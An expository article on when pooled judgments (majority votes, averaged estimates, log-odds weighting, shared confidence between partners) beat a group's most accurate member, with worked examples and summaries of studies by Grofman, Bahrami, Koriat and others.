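# When Pooled Judgments Beat the Most Accurate Judge

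## How a group can beat its best member, and when it cannot

Judgment aggregation combines several people's answers to the same question into one. Hospitals use it when two radiologists read the same scan, firms when they average sales forecasts, and AI developers when several paid raters grade the same output. Theorists have known since the eighteenth century that the combined answer can be more accurate than the people who supply it. Which of them it beats, and by how much, depends mostly on how close they are in skill and how often they make the same mistakes.

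Suppose three raters sort statements into true and false. Rater A is right 80% of the time, raters B and C are each right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the group adopts the majority answer, it is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than A alone. If B and C are replaced by two people who are each right 65% of the time, the majority is right 78.7% of the time, so the group would do better to let A decide everything.

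### Two benchmarks

The second group's vote was almost nine points more accurate than its average member, whose accuracy is the mean across the individual judges, here 70%. It was more than one point less accurate than its best member, the judge with the highest accuracy on the task, here A with 80%. Claims that crowds are wise usually rest on a comparison with the average member, but anyone deciding whether to consult a crowd or an expert needs to compare the crowd with its best member.

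Averaging two judges' numerical estimates never does worse than the average judge, at least on a convex measure of error such as absolute distance from the truth. Suppose the true value is 100 and the judges guess 95 and 125. They miss by 5 and 25, or 15 on average, but the mean of their guesses, 110, misses by only 10 because their errors partly cancel. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions about combining opinions*, say that two estimates bracket the truth when they fall on different sides of it. Measured by absolute distance, averaging beats the average judge over a series of estimates if the judges ever bracket the truth, and ties if they never do. For example, guesses of 110 and 130 average to 120, which misses by 20, the same as the judges' average miss. But averaging can still lose to the better judge, who missed by only 5 in the first example.

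Many people do not realize that averaging estimates can beat the average judge, which is easier than beating the best one. Participants in the experiments of *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* commonly concluded that the average of two estimates would be no more accurate than the average judge.

Majority votes come with a weaker guarantee. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, describe a group of one infallible voter and two others who are each right only 28% of the time. Because two voters do worse than a coin toss, the majority is right only 48% of the time, while the average member is right 52% of the time. When all three do better than a coin toss, the majority is always at least as accurate as the average member.

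The best member is harder to beat than the average member partly because the best member of a larger group tends to be more accurate. If members are drawn at random from a large population, a formula that Grofman and colleagues take from earlier work on group performance puts the best of three at the 75th percentile on average and the best of nine at the 90th. The average member's expected accuracy does not change with group size.

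*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* pooled participants' answers to questions from many subject areas, using the median answer, or the most popular one for categorical questions. The pooled answer ranked at roughly the 65th percentile of individuals, so it was better than the typical participant's but worse than those of about a third of participants. However, the crowd was more consistent from question to question than any one person tended to be.

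### Four combination rules

A combination rule turns several judgments of one case into one answer. The majority rule adopts the answer most judges gave, counting each vote equally. Averaging is the equivalent for numerical judgments. Following the best member is also a combination rule, though a degenerate one, because it ignores everyone else's answers. The confidence rule adopts the answer of the judge who is most confident about that case.

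Two judges answering a yes-or-no question cannot beat the better judge by votes alone, provided each judge is as accurate on the "yes" cases as on the "no" cases. When they agree, the group gives the better judge's answer. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan show in *Are Two Better than One?* that tossing a coin when they disagree gives the pair an accuracy exactly halfway between its members'. Always siding with the better judge only matches that judge's accuracy. Fifić and Gigerenzer (2014) similarly find in *Are two interviewers better than one?* that, under quite general conditions, two job interviewers are on average no better than the best one.

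Confidence can break this deadlock. Suppose judge A is right 95% of the time on half the cases and 65% on the other half, while judge B is right 90% of the time on half and 50% on the other half. The cases where A is strong are independent of those where B is strong, and each judge knows which kind of case they are judging. Overall, A is right 80% of the time and B 70%. Following the more confident judge gives 86%, because B decides the cases where B is sure and A is not. A vote that ignored confidence would lose this contribution from the weaker judge. The example generously assumes that both judges know how reliable they are and express it on the same scale.

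### Three raters with one vote each

With three judges, a majority vote can beat the best judge even if it ignores confidence. Suppose the judges have accuracies a, b and c, with a the highest, and their errors are independent, so knowing whether one judge is wrong on a case doesn't help predict whether the others are.

The majority departs from A's answer only when B and C agree with each other against A. Sometimes this rescues the group: A is wrong and the other two are right, which happens with probability (1−a)bc. Sometimes it spoils a correct answer: A is right and the other two are wrong, which happens with probability a(1−b)(1−c). Starting from A's own accuracy, adding the rescues and subtracting the spoiled cases gives the accuracy of the majority:

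a + (1−a)bc − a(1−b)(1−c) = ab + ac + bc − 2abc

Pooling therefore beats A exactly when the rescues outnumber the spoiled cases, that is, when (1−a)bc is larger than a(1−b)(1−c). Dividing both sides by the error rates turns this into a comparison of odds:

[b/(1−b)] × [c/(1−c)] > a/(1−a)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A rater with accuracy p has log-odds of ln(p/(1−p)), which are zero for a coin-tosser and grow without limit as p nears 100%. The majority beats the best rater only if the best rater's log-odds are smaller than the sum of the other two raters' log-odds.

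In the opening example, B and C correct A on 9.8% of statements and wrongly overrule A on 7.2%, a net gain of 2.6 points. If B and C were each 65% accurate, they would correct A on 8.5% and wrongly overrule A on 9.8%, a net loss. The table adds a few more groups, the last two from *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984).

| Best rater | Other two raters | Best rater's log-odds | Other two, added | Majority is right | Against the best rater |
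|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70, 0.70 | 1.39 | 1.69 | 0.826 | wins |
| 0.80 | 0.65, 0.65 | 1.39 | 1.24 | 0.787 | loses |
| 0.90 | 0.75, 0.75 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.900 | breaks even |
| 0.80 | 0.75, 0.60 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 0.810 | wins |
| 0.70 | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.719 | wins |
| 0.70 | 0.60, 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.673 | loses |

When B and C are equally good, each needs more than half of A's log-odds for the group to beat A. If A is right 99% of the time, partners who are each right 91% of the time are good enough, even though each makes about nine times as many mistakes as A. The allowed ratio of mistakes is smaller when A is less accurate. If A is right 80% of the time, B and C must each be right more than two-thirds of the time, and if A is right 70% of the time, more than about 60%. Experiments with pairs of observers and with doctors have since found that real groups, too,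 outperform their best member mainly when the members are about equally accurate.

Equal raters always satisfy the condition, since twice a positive number is more than the number itself. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, treated this case in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that all voters have the same accuracy, above one half, and vote independently. The majority then becomes more accurate with each pair of voters added, and its accuracy approaches certainty. It does so quickly. According to Grofman and colleagues, thirteen voters who are each right 80% of the time form a majority that is right more than 99% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and large groups are almost surely wrong. Because all of Condorcet's voters are equally accurate, the best member is no better than the average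 one, so the theorem does not distinguish between beating the best member and beating the average.

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan extend the theorem to unequal voters by asking when a group that already votes by majority should admit two more. They find that the newcomers help if the sum of their log-odds exceeds the log-odds of the best existing member. For example, a committee of any size whose members are all right 70% of the time should admit a pair who are right 60% and 65% of the time, even though both are less accurate than every current member. The two new votes change the outcome only when the old members split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. A one-vote margin among many 70% voters is only about as strong as the evidence from one such voter, so two slightly weaker voters who agree outweigh it.

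By the same arithmetic, a stronger committee can become less accurate when it adds members who are much better than a coin toss. Three members who are each right 90% of the time reach 97.2% by majority vote. If two people who are right 70% of the time join them and everyone gets one vote, accuracy falls to 96.3%.

### Averaging two numerical estimates

For numerical estimates, the counterpart to accuracy is a judge's root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error size (square the errors, average them, take the square root). Let the stronger judge's error be 1 unit and the weaker judge's be k units, so the error ratio k is at least 1. Let r be the error correlation, which for estimates measures how much the two judges tend to miss in the same direction. It is 0 when one judge's miss doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 when the two misses always move together.

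The error of an average is half the sum of the two errors. Squaring it and taking the mean over many cases gives

(1 + k² + 2rk) / 4

The stronger judge alone has a mean squared error of 1. Averaging wins if the expression is below 1, so if k² + 2rk − 3 < 0, and solving that quadratic for k gives the condition

k < −r + √(r² + 3)

| Error correlation r | Largest error ratio k at which averaging still pays |
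|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 1 |

If two judges' errors are independent, their average beats the better judge as long as the weaker judge's typical error is less than 73% larger. At a correlation of 0.5, that limit falls to 30%. At a correlation of 1, the average can at best tie the better judge, because there is no independent error to cancel. Suppose one forecaster typically misses by 10 units and another by 15. If their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts typically misses by about 9.0 units, which is better than either forecaster alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average misses by about 10.9 units, which is worse than the better forecaster alone.

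In their 2009 paper *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, the Duke University decision researchers Jack Soll and Richard Larrick examine the choice between averaging two judges' estimates and choosing one. As Bednarik and Schultze (2015) summarize it in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, their model has three factors, which are how far the judges differ in ability, how likely the person combining the estimates is to notice which judge is better, and how much the information in the two estimates overlaps. Averaging is more accurate in most situations. Choosing one judge is more accurate when the difference in ability is large and easy to spot, and its advantage grows when both judges share a bias. In Soll and Larrick's four experiments, however, participants chose one estimate in close to half of the cases and averaged in only about a fifth.

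### When judges make the same mistakes

Shared errors hurt a group of voters just as they hurt a group of forecasters. Suppose that B and C, the two 70% raters in the earlier example, begin to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same manual. Their accuracies don't change, and the errors of A, the 80% rater, remain independent of theirs. B and C now agree more often, whether right or wrong, so they overrule A more often. Since A is right 80% of the time, most of the extra overrulings replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The majority's accuracy is 0.826 minus 0.126 times the correlation between B and C, so a correlation of about 0.21 erases its advantage over A. At a correlation of 0.5, the majority is right only 76% of the time.

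Large crowds can be more fragile still. Grofman and colleagues describe a crowd in which each member copies an opinion leader with probability 0.2 and otherwise votes independently. Everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time when voting independently. When the leader is right, each follower is right with probability 0.68 (0.2 plus 0.8 times 0.6), and a large majority is almost certainly right. When the leader is wrong, each follower is right with probability 0.48, and a large majority is almost certainly wrong. A large crowd is therefore right about 60% of the time, the same as its leader, and loses the entire gain that Condorcet's theorem predicts for independent voters. The correlation between any two followers' errors is only 0.04, too small to notice by comparing two people's answers on a few dozen cases.

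Correlated errors can also help a group. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom, chosen at random on each occasion, is sure to be wrong, while the other two are each independently right with probability 0.9. Every voter is then right 60% of the time. Three independent voters with that accuracy would reach 64.8% by majority, and three who always made identical mistakes would stay at 60%. These three reach 81%, because each voter's failures tend to come when the others succeed. Whenever all three agree, they are wrong. Individual accuracy is the same in all three groups, so the whole difference comes from how their mistakes overlap. Real groups with such strongly opposed errors must be rare.

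At the other extreme, the weaker judge is right only on cases the stronger one also gets right. Fifić and Gigerenzer find that extra interviewers add nothing in that situation, and help only where they catch candidates the others miss.

Making judges err differently often makes them less accurate. Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer (2012) studied this trade-off by computer simulation in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* Their simulated agents used cues of varying reliability to decide which of two options scored higher on some criterion. One kind of agent checked the cues from most to least reliable and decided on the first that distinguished the options. The other kind checked them in random order. Agents of the first kind were more accurate individually, but they all reasoned identically, so a hundred of them were exactly as accurate as one. Agents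 of the second kind were more varied, and a majority vote among them drew on more of the available cues.

When the cues were similarly reliable, more than four random searchers voting together beat the expert. When the cues differed greatly in reliability, even a hundred random searchers did far worse than a single expert, since most of the extra information they gathered was poor. The researchers then added random errors to the cue values that agents saw. Individual accuracy fell, but group accuracy rose at first and peaked at an intermediate level of error, because the errors kept the agents from all being wrong at once. The agents were simulated and followed simple rules, so the size of the effect in a real committee is unknown. The simulations do show that whether a varied group of weak judges beats one strong judge can change even when the group's voting rule stays the same.

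### Weighting votes by log-odds

The groups that lost to their best member all did so only because their rule gave the weaker judges' votes as much weight as the best judge's. Weighting each vote correctly would avoid the loss. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) derived the correct weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman present the same theorem. If errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate rule is a weighted majority in which each judge's vote counts in proportion to that judge's log-odds of being correct.

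The weighted rule expresses the condition from the three-rater case in another form. It adds up the log-odds of the judges' accuracies on each side and picks the side with the larger total. With accuracies of 80%, 65% and 65%, A's weight is 1.39 and the other two judges' combined weight is 1.24, so the rule always follows A, the best member. With 80%, 70% and 70%, the other two together outweigh A, so the rule becomes a plain majority vote. Shapley and Grofman point out that a judge's proper weight depends only on that judge's accuracy, not on who else is in the group. The other members' weights do affect how much influence that judge has on the outcome.

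Their example of five voters shows that the weighted rule can do better than either simple option. Two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Following one of the best yields 90%. A plain majority yields 87.7%, so pooling with equal votes does damage. The log-odds weights are 2.20 for each strong voter and 0.41 for each weak one, which means that the two strong voters decide whenever they agree, and the three weak ones, by majority among themselves, break the tie when they do not. That yields 92.7%. Three people who are barely better than a coin toss have improved on two experts, because the rule consults them only where the experts cancel out. (The weights printed in Shapley and Grofman's paper are smaller, since they are base-10 logarithms despite the label saying base e. Changing the base rescales all the weights alike and alters no decision.)

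If the members' accuracies are known and their errors are independent, the log-odds rule never does worse than the best member. It is the optimal weighted rule, and the weighted rules include giving the best member all the weight. Adding a weak judge who is better than a coin toss therefore cannot harm a correctly weighted group; at worst, the judge's vote has too little weight to change the decision.

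Estimates can be weighted in a similar way. Bednarik and Schultze show that with independent, unbiased errors, the best weight for each judge is inversely proportional to that judge's error variance (the square of the typical error). If one judge's typical error is twice the other's, the better judge should get 80% of the weight. A plain average then has a typical error 12% larger than the better judge's own, and the weighted average has one 11% smaller. Under these conditions the weaker estimate should always get some weight, however wide the gap in ability, whereas a weak vote can have no effect on the outcome. When errors are correlated, the best weight on the weaker judge shrinks as the correlation r grows, and reaches zero when r equals 1/k, where k is the ratio of the weaker judge's typical error to the better judge's. If the weaker judge has twice the error and r is 0.5, giving that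 judge any positive weight makes the answer worse.

Weighting is hard to use in practice because somebody has to know how accurate each judge is. Bednarik and Schultze work out what happens when the person combining two estimates misjudges the ratio of the judges' error variances. If two judges are equally accurate but one believes the other's error variance is three times as large as her own, she will give her own estimate a weight of 75% and the other's 25%. The combined estimate then has 62.5% of a single judge's error variance, compared with 50% for a plain average. It still has less error than she would get by choosing one estimate, because her mistaken belief would lead her to choose her own and gain nothing over working alone. Plain averaging is safer than weighting or choosing when differences in ability are small or hard to see, because it requires no belief about who is better.

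A group can also average only a few of its better judges, a compromise between using the full crowd and relying on a single expert. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) presents four studies in which this strategy matched or beat averaging the entire crowd under a wide range of conditions. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* reports similar advice from Soll, who recommends the strategy mainly for crowds of thirty or more whose members have a record that allows a ranking. Dropping the weakest judges is a crude form of weighting, in which some judges get zero weight and the rest get equal weights, and it requires only a rough ranking. But a group that has never seen the correct answers does not yet know which of its members is the best.

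## Pairs of observers looking for a faint target

In theory, two judges who share how confident they are can be more accurate together than the better one alone. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues tested this in *Optimally interacting minds* (2010) with pairs of people who looked for a faint target on a screen. Pairs beat their better member when they were about equally good at the task, and a model of shared confidence predicted how close in skill they had to be.

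### The task and the measure

On each trial, both partners saw two displays, one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. Each display held six small striped patches in a ring. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the others, and the partners had to say whether that display came first or second. According to *Joint perceptual decision-making*, they sat at right angles to each other in a dark room, each in front of a screen that showed the same images.

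Each partner first chose privately, then learned the other's choice. If they agreed, their shared choice stood. If they disagreed, they talked for as long as they liked until they settled on a joint answer. In most of the experiments, the researchers then told them which answer was correct.

An observer's accuracy depends on how faint the target is, so Bahrami and colleagues measured perceptual sensitivity instead. They plotted how often an observer answered "second display" against the contrast difference between the displays at the target's location, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the points. The curve is steep for a sharp-eyed observer, who switches abruptly from "first" to "second" as the difference changes sign, and rises slowly for a poor one. The steepest slope of the curve, s, is the observer's sensitivity. The researchers fitted a curve to each pair's joint answers in the same way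 to measure the pair's sensitivity.

The slope reflects how noisy the observer's perception is. If an observer's impressions of the contrast difference scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of σ, then s = 1/(σ√(2π)), so halving the noise doubles the sensitivity. When the target's contrast is 3.5 percentage points higher than that of the other patches, an observer with σ = 4 points is right 81% of the time, and an observer with σ = 8 points, who is half as sensitive, is right 67% of the time.

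### Four models of what partners share

Bahrami and colleagues compared four models of what information the partners share. Each model has a formula for the highest sensitivity a pair can reach, given its members' individual sensitivities s₁ and s₂.

- **Coin flip.** The partners exchange only their answers and settle disagreements at random. The pair's sensitivity is the average, (s₁ + s₂)/2.
- **Better observer.** The partners exchange only their answers, but feedback teaches them which of them is more accurate, and they follow that person. The pair's sensitivity is max(s₁, s₂).
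- **Shared confidence.** The partners also tell each other how sure they are on each trial, and they follow the surer one. The pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2.
- **Shared signals.** Each partner conveys the contrast difference they perceived and, separately, how noisy their perception is. The pair's sensitivity is √(s₁² + s₂²).

| Partners' sensitivities | Coin flip | Better observer | Shared confidence | Shared signals |
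|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 and 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.12 | 2.24 |
| 2 and 0.8 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 2.15 |

The shared-confidence formula follows from how the model defines confidence. An observer's impression on a trial is the true contrast difference plus random noise. The sign of the impression determines the answer, and its size divided by the observer's usual noise determines the confidence. For example, an impression of +6 points from someone whose noise is 4 points gives a ratio of +1.5. Following the more confident partner gives the same answer as adding the two partners' ratios and taking the sign of the sum, because the ratio with the larger size determines that sign.

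Each ratio has a standard deviation of 1, so if the partners' noise is independent, the sum has a standard deviation of √2. The mean of the sum is the true contrast difference times (1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂), and this factor is proportional to s₁ + s₂. The pair therefore behaves like a single observer with sensitivity (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

The pair beats its better member if this exceeds the better member's sensitivity, that is, if

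(s_min + s_max)/√2 > s_max

Multiplying both sides by √2 and subtracting s_max gives

s_min > (√2 − 1) × s_max ≈ 0.41 × s_max

A pair does better than its stronger partner alone only if the weaker partner has more than about 41% of the stronger partner's sensitivity. Partners with sensitivities of 2 and 1 have a ratio of 50%, and the pair reaches 2.12. Partners with sensitivities of 2 and 0.8 have a ratio of 40%, and the pair reaches 1.98, slightly worse than the stronger partner alone.

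Near the threshold, the gains and losses in accuracy are small. Suppose the target is just strong enough for the better partner to be right 80% of the time. A partner with half the sensitivity is then right 66% of the time, and the pair is right 81% of the time. If both partners were as good as the better one, the pair would be right 88% of the time. At the threshold, the weaker partner is right about 64% of the time.

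A partner who could not see the target at all would pull the pair down from 80% to 72%. This partner's impressions are all noise, but about a third of them are still larger than one standard deviation. The model has the partner report these as confidently as a good observer reports a real target, because it divides each impression by the observer's own noise, which puts both partners on the same scale whatever their skill. A poor observer who knew her accuracy was low could report less confidence on every judgment, and the pair would lose less.

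Under the shared-signals model, a weaker partner never makes the pair less accurate than its better member. The pair can weight each impression in inverse proportion to its error variance, so a noisy impression gets little weight. This is also the best way to weight two numerical estimates. Researchers had used the model to describe how one person combines information from different senses, but it was unclear whether two people could do the same by talking.

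### Four experiments

In each of the 15 pairs in Experiment 1, the weaker partner had more than half of the stronger partner's sensitivity. The pairs' joint answers were more sensitive than the better partner's own answers (t(14) = 5.24, p < 0.001). This result ruled out the coin-flip and better-observer models, under which a pair can at best match its better member. It could not distinguish the shared-confidence model from the shared-signals model, because the two make similar predictions when partners are this similar.

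To tell these two apart, Bahrami and colleagues made the partners unequal in Experiment 2. On each trial, they added heavy visual noise to the display of one partner, both or neither, chosen at random, without telling the participants. Eleven pairs took part. When both partners had noise, or neither did, the pairs again beat their better member (t(10) = 2.50, p = 0.03 and t(10) = 3.38, p = 0.007). When only one partner had noise, the gain disappeared (t(21) = 0.68, p = 0.54). The shared-signals model predicted a gain here too, but the pairs fell significantly short of that prediction (t(21) = 4.52, p < 0.001). In most cases where the weaker partner had less than 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair did worse than its better member.

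The shared-confidence model also predicts how the gain should grow as the partners become more alike in sensitivity. The pair's sensitivity divided by the better partner's should rise linearly with the ratio s_min/s_max, with a slope and an intercept of 0.71. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.60 and an intercept of 0.74, so it crossed the break-even point at a ratio of about 0.43. The fit is less secure than one would infer from its p-value (below 10⁻⁷), because the test treated 44 data points from only 11 pairs as independent.

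The hidden noise also made the partners' problem unusually hard. Because it came and went at random, neither partner could learn who was weaker on a given trial. Partners whose skills differ consistently have more chance to notice the difference and adjust.

Experiment 3 tested whether pairs need to communicate. Fourteen pairs did the same task, but the partners could exchange only their choices. When they disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to decide for both. They still learned the correct answer after each trial, so they could find out which of them was better. The pairs did no better than their better member (t(13) = 0.18, p = 0.85), as the better-observer model predicts, and fell well short of what shared confidence would have allowed (t(13) = 5.91, p < 0.0001).

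In Experiment 4, 11 pairs could talk but never learned the correct answers. These pairs beat their better member (t(10) = 2.68, p = 0.022), and their sensitivity did not differ significantly from the shared-confidence prediction (t(10) = 1.16, p = 0.27). Pairs can therefore benefit from working together even when no one can tell them whether they were right.

Bahrami and colleagues concede that their data cannot rule out that partners shared both what they saw and how reliable it was, as in the shared-signals model, but used that information poorly. They think this is unlikely because they never observed a pair discussing contrast and reliability separately. They also leave open whether the same limit applies to other kinds of joint decisions. Part of their evidence for the shared-confidence model is that they detected no difference from its predictions, but with 11 to 15 pairs per experiment,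 they could easily have missed a modest one.

Psychologists had often blamed groups' failure to match their best member on bad group dynamics, such as members slacking off or competing with each other. But in the shared-confidence model, two partners who cooperate fully and report their confidence honestly can still do worse than the better one alone, because neither can tell how reliable the other's confidence is. Bahrami and colleagues advise people with very different sensitivities to rely on the more sensitive person instead of collaborating on such decisions.

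### Replacing discussion with the confidence rule

If partners gain only by exchanging confidence, they may not need to talk. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) tested this by having 38 people do the contrast task alone and rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. He then sorted them into 19 virtual pairs whose members were about equally accurate, rescaled the ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread, and applied the confidence rule to each trial.

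The confidence rule was right on 69.9% of trials, compared with 67.8% for the better partner, and it beat the better partner in 18 of the 19 pairs. Adding a third person to each pair and following the most confident of the three raised accuracy to 71.9%. The rule also beat the better partner when Koriat used the ratings without rescaling them, and on a second task in which people judged which of two European countries had the larger area or population.

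The gain of two percentage points is smaller than the shared-confidence formula allows. If all trials had been equally difficult, two partners as good as Koriat's could have reached about 74% by sharing their confidence perfectly. His participants' ratings evidently captured only part of what the model assumes partners can convey.

### Questions that most people get wrong

The confidence rule works only if the more confident person is more likely to be right. Koriat argues that confidence tracks how popular an answer is, rather than whether it is correct. In his account, a person answers a question by sampling a few clues from a pool that people with similar experience share. The person chooses the answer that most of the sampled clues favor, and feels more confident the more the clues agree. Confident people therefore tend to be right when most of the shared clues point to the truth, and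 wrong when most of them mislead. For example, if two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

Koriat tested this by asking people which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. He deliberately included many items that most people get wrong, and again formed virtual pairs, 19 for the lines and 20 for the shapes. The table combines the results of both tasks.

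| Whose answer the pair adopts | Items most people got right | Items most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More confident partner on each item | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| Better partner | 82.5% | 26.6% |

On the items that most people got wrong, the confidence rule did worse than even the weaker partner, who was right 25.2% of the time. Following the less confident partner would have worked best, at 31.9%. Condorcet's theorem has a similar reversal when voters are right less than half the time. Someone who knew which questions were deceptive could follow the less confident partner on those, but identifying them requires knowing at least some of the correct answers.

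Shared misconceptions are a form of correlated error, and Koriat's data also show that the rule works better when partners err independently. He had the same people repeat the line and shape tasks a week later and treated each person's two attempts as a pair. On items that most people got right, the more confident of one person's two answers was right 2.7 percentage points more often than the less confident one. For two different people, the difference was 6.6 points. The correlation between answers was 0.63 within one person and 0.02 between two people.

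Discussion might protect a pair from this problem, because partners can give reasons as well as confidence ratings. Koriat tested this in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), with 80 real pairs who first answered alone and then discussed each item until they agreed. Half the pairs compared irregular lines, and the other half judged geographical statements such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida", which is false although most people believe it. Both sets included items most people get right and items most people get wrong.

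In the geography experiment, discussion raised accuracy from 79% to 89% on items that most people got right, but lowered it from 34% to 21% on deceptive items, which most people got wrong. The line experiment showed the same pattern. Averaged over all items, discussion made no significant difference in either experiment, but this depended on how many deceptive items Koriat had included. Deceptive items are probably much rarer in an ordinary sample.

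The participants also became more confident after discussion, even when their joint answer was wrong. On the deceptive geography items, their confidence averaged 84% in wrong joint answers and 80% in their individual answers to the same items. When they answered alone again afterward, they got only 26% of the deceptive items right, down from 34% before the discussion. A confident joint answer is therefore weak evidence that the partners have corrected each other's mistakes.

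Koriat also compared these discussions with the answers the confidence rule would have given. On items that most people got right, discussion was more accurate than the rule and about as accurate as the better partner. On items that most people got wrong, it was less accurate than the rule and about as accurate as the worse partner. Unlike in 2012, the rule did not beat the better partner even on the easier items. Koriat suggests this is because he had not matched these partners for accuracy. Part of the shortfall may also arise because he identified the better partner from scores on as few as seven items, so some "better" partners had probably just been lucky.

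These results may not extend to problems with provable answers. Koriat cites work by Trouche and colleagues in which groups solving such problems tended to adopt the correct answer if any member had found it, even when that member was less confident than the others. People comparing irregular lines by eye or recalling a map have no comparable way to prove a partner wrong.

### Unequal partners and the confidence rule

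Koriat's 2012 experiments used partners of similar accuracy, so they left open whether the confidence rule also works for unequal pairs. *Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) examined this with 29 real pairs of male friends, who each completed 256 trials of the contrast task. Each man marked his answer and confidence on a line, up to five steps to either side of the midpoint. The partners then saw each other's marks, and when they disagreed, the computer randomly chose one of them to decide for the pair. In 14 pairs the partners could share only these marks, and in the other 15 they could also talk. The two groups' results did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

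Bang and colleagues then calculated what the confidence rule would have answered on the same trials. It beat the better partner only when the weaker partner had more than about 60% of the better partner's sensitivity, and did worse below that. At that ratio, the shared-confidence formula predicts a 13% gain in sensitivity, so the rule applied to actual ratings requires more closely matched partners than the formula predicts. The men's confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right, with an average rank correlation of 0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

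The real pairs handled unequal skill better than the rule did. When the weaker partner had more than 80% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pairs' joint decisions were about as good as the rule's. Below 80%, the joint decisions were better, and their advantage grew as the gap in sensitivity widened. This comparison is with the rule, not with the better partner working alone, so unequal pairs may still have done worse than their better member would have alone.

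The pairs' advantage seems to come partly from partners learning how far to trust each other's confidence. Bang and colleagues measured how well each man's ratings separated his correct answers from his mistakes. The man whose ratings were more informative tended to get his way in more of the disagreements, which explained about 30% of the variation between pairs. The pairs learned the correct answer after each trial, which would have helped them judge whose confidence to trust. The researchers acknowledge that the advantage over the rule might disappear without this feedback, although earlier work by the same group found that feedback only sped up the gains from interaction.

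Rescaling the ratings slightly improved the confidence rule for similar partners and slightly worsened it for dissimilar ones. Similar partners may differ only in how they use the scale, in which case rescaling removes an irrelevant difference. But if the weaker partner is less confident because he is less accurate, rescaling erases useful information. Bang and colleagues also tried following whichever partner answered faster, on the theory that people answer faster when they are sure. This beat the better partner in only five of the 29 pairs, though a programming error had corrupted some of the response times.

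Discussion may help pairs more on general-knowledge questions than on contrast judgments. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, had 105 pairs answer general-knowledge questions in three conditions: without interacting, after seeing the partner's answer and confidence rating, and after a discussion. Accuracy was highest overall after discussion. Pairs of habitually unconfident people gained as much from seeing ratings as from talking, while pairs with at least one habitually confident member gained more from talking. The researchers measured these gains against the partners' individual answers, which are easier to beat than the better partner's accuracy.

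### Replications with touch, added noise and changing scenes

Partners can also share confidence through physical force. Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel ran the contrast task with 17 pairs who could neither see nor hear each other (*Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, 2019). Each partner answered by moving a handle to the left or right. When they disagreed, motors made the two handles move together, so each partner could feel how hard the other was pushing.

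Pairs in which the weaker partner had more than 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity beat their better member (p < 0.001), and pairs below 40% did worse than their better member (p < 0.0001). The number of trials suggests that 13 pairs were above the threshold and only four below it, but the paper's test statistics imply 19 pairs, so its exact p-values should be read with some caution. A joint decision took about 3 seconds, compared with about 14 seconds for a sample of Bahrami and colleagues' talking pairs. The partners seem to have conveyed confidence by moving early and pushing hard. The direction in which a handle first left a small zone around its starting position predicted 88.5% of the joint choices.

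A replication in Taiwan was at first inconclusive. In *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency*, Hsieh, Fifić and Yang (2020) ran the contrast task with seven pairs who could see each other's confidence ratings but could not talk. Four pairs beat their better member, and the gain did not rise significantly with the partners' similarity in sensitivity (p = 0.37). However, there were only seven pairs, and the partners' similarity varied little across them because the weaker partner always had more than 60% of the stronger one's sensitivity.

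The researchers then asked people to say whether a faint striped patch was present. Of the 23 pairs, 10 had extra noise on one partner's display. The gain now rose clearly with the similarity of the partners' sensitivities (p < 0.001), and pairs matched their stronger member when the weaker one was about 57% as sensitive.

The table compares the ratios at which pairs broke even with their better member. The figures for Bahrami and colleagues and for Pezzulo and colleagues come from solving their fitted lines for zero gain.

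| Source | How the pair decided | Pairs | Break-even ratio s_min/s_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-confidence model | Follow the surer partner | – | 0.41 |
| Bahrami and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Discussion | 11 | 0.43 |
| Pezzulo and colleagues | Touch | 17 | 0.53 |
| Hsieh and colleagues, second task | Visible ratings | 23 | 0.57 |
| Bang and colleagues | Confidence rule | 29 | 0.6 |

All four estimates from data are above the theoretical 0.41, as one would expect if people convey their confidence imperfectly. The samples are small and the tasks differ, so the order of the four may not mean much. A weaker partner with 50% of the stronger one's sensitivity would help some of these pairs and hurt others, while one with 80% would probably help under any of these methods.

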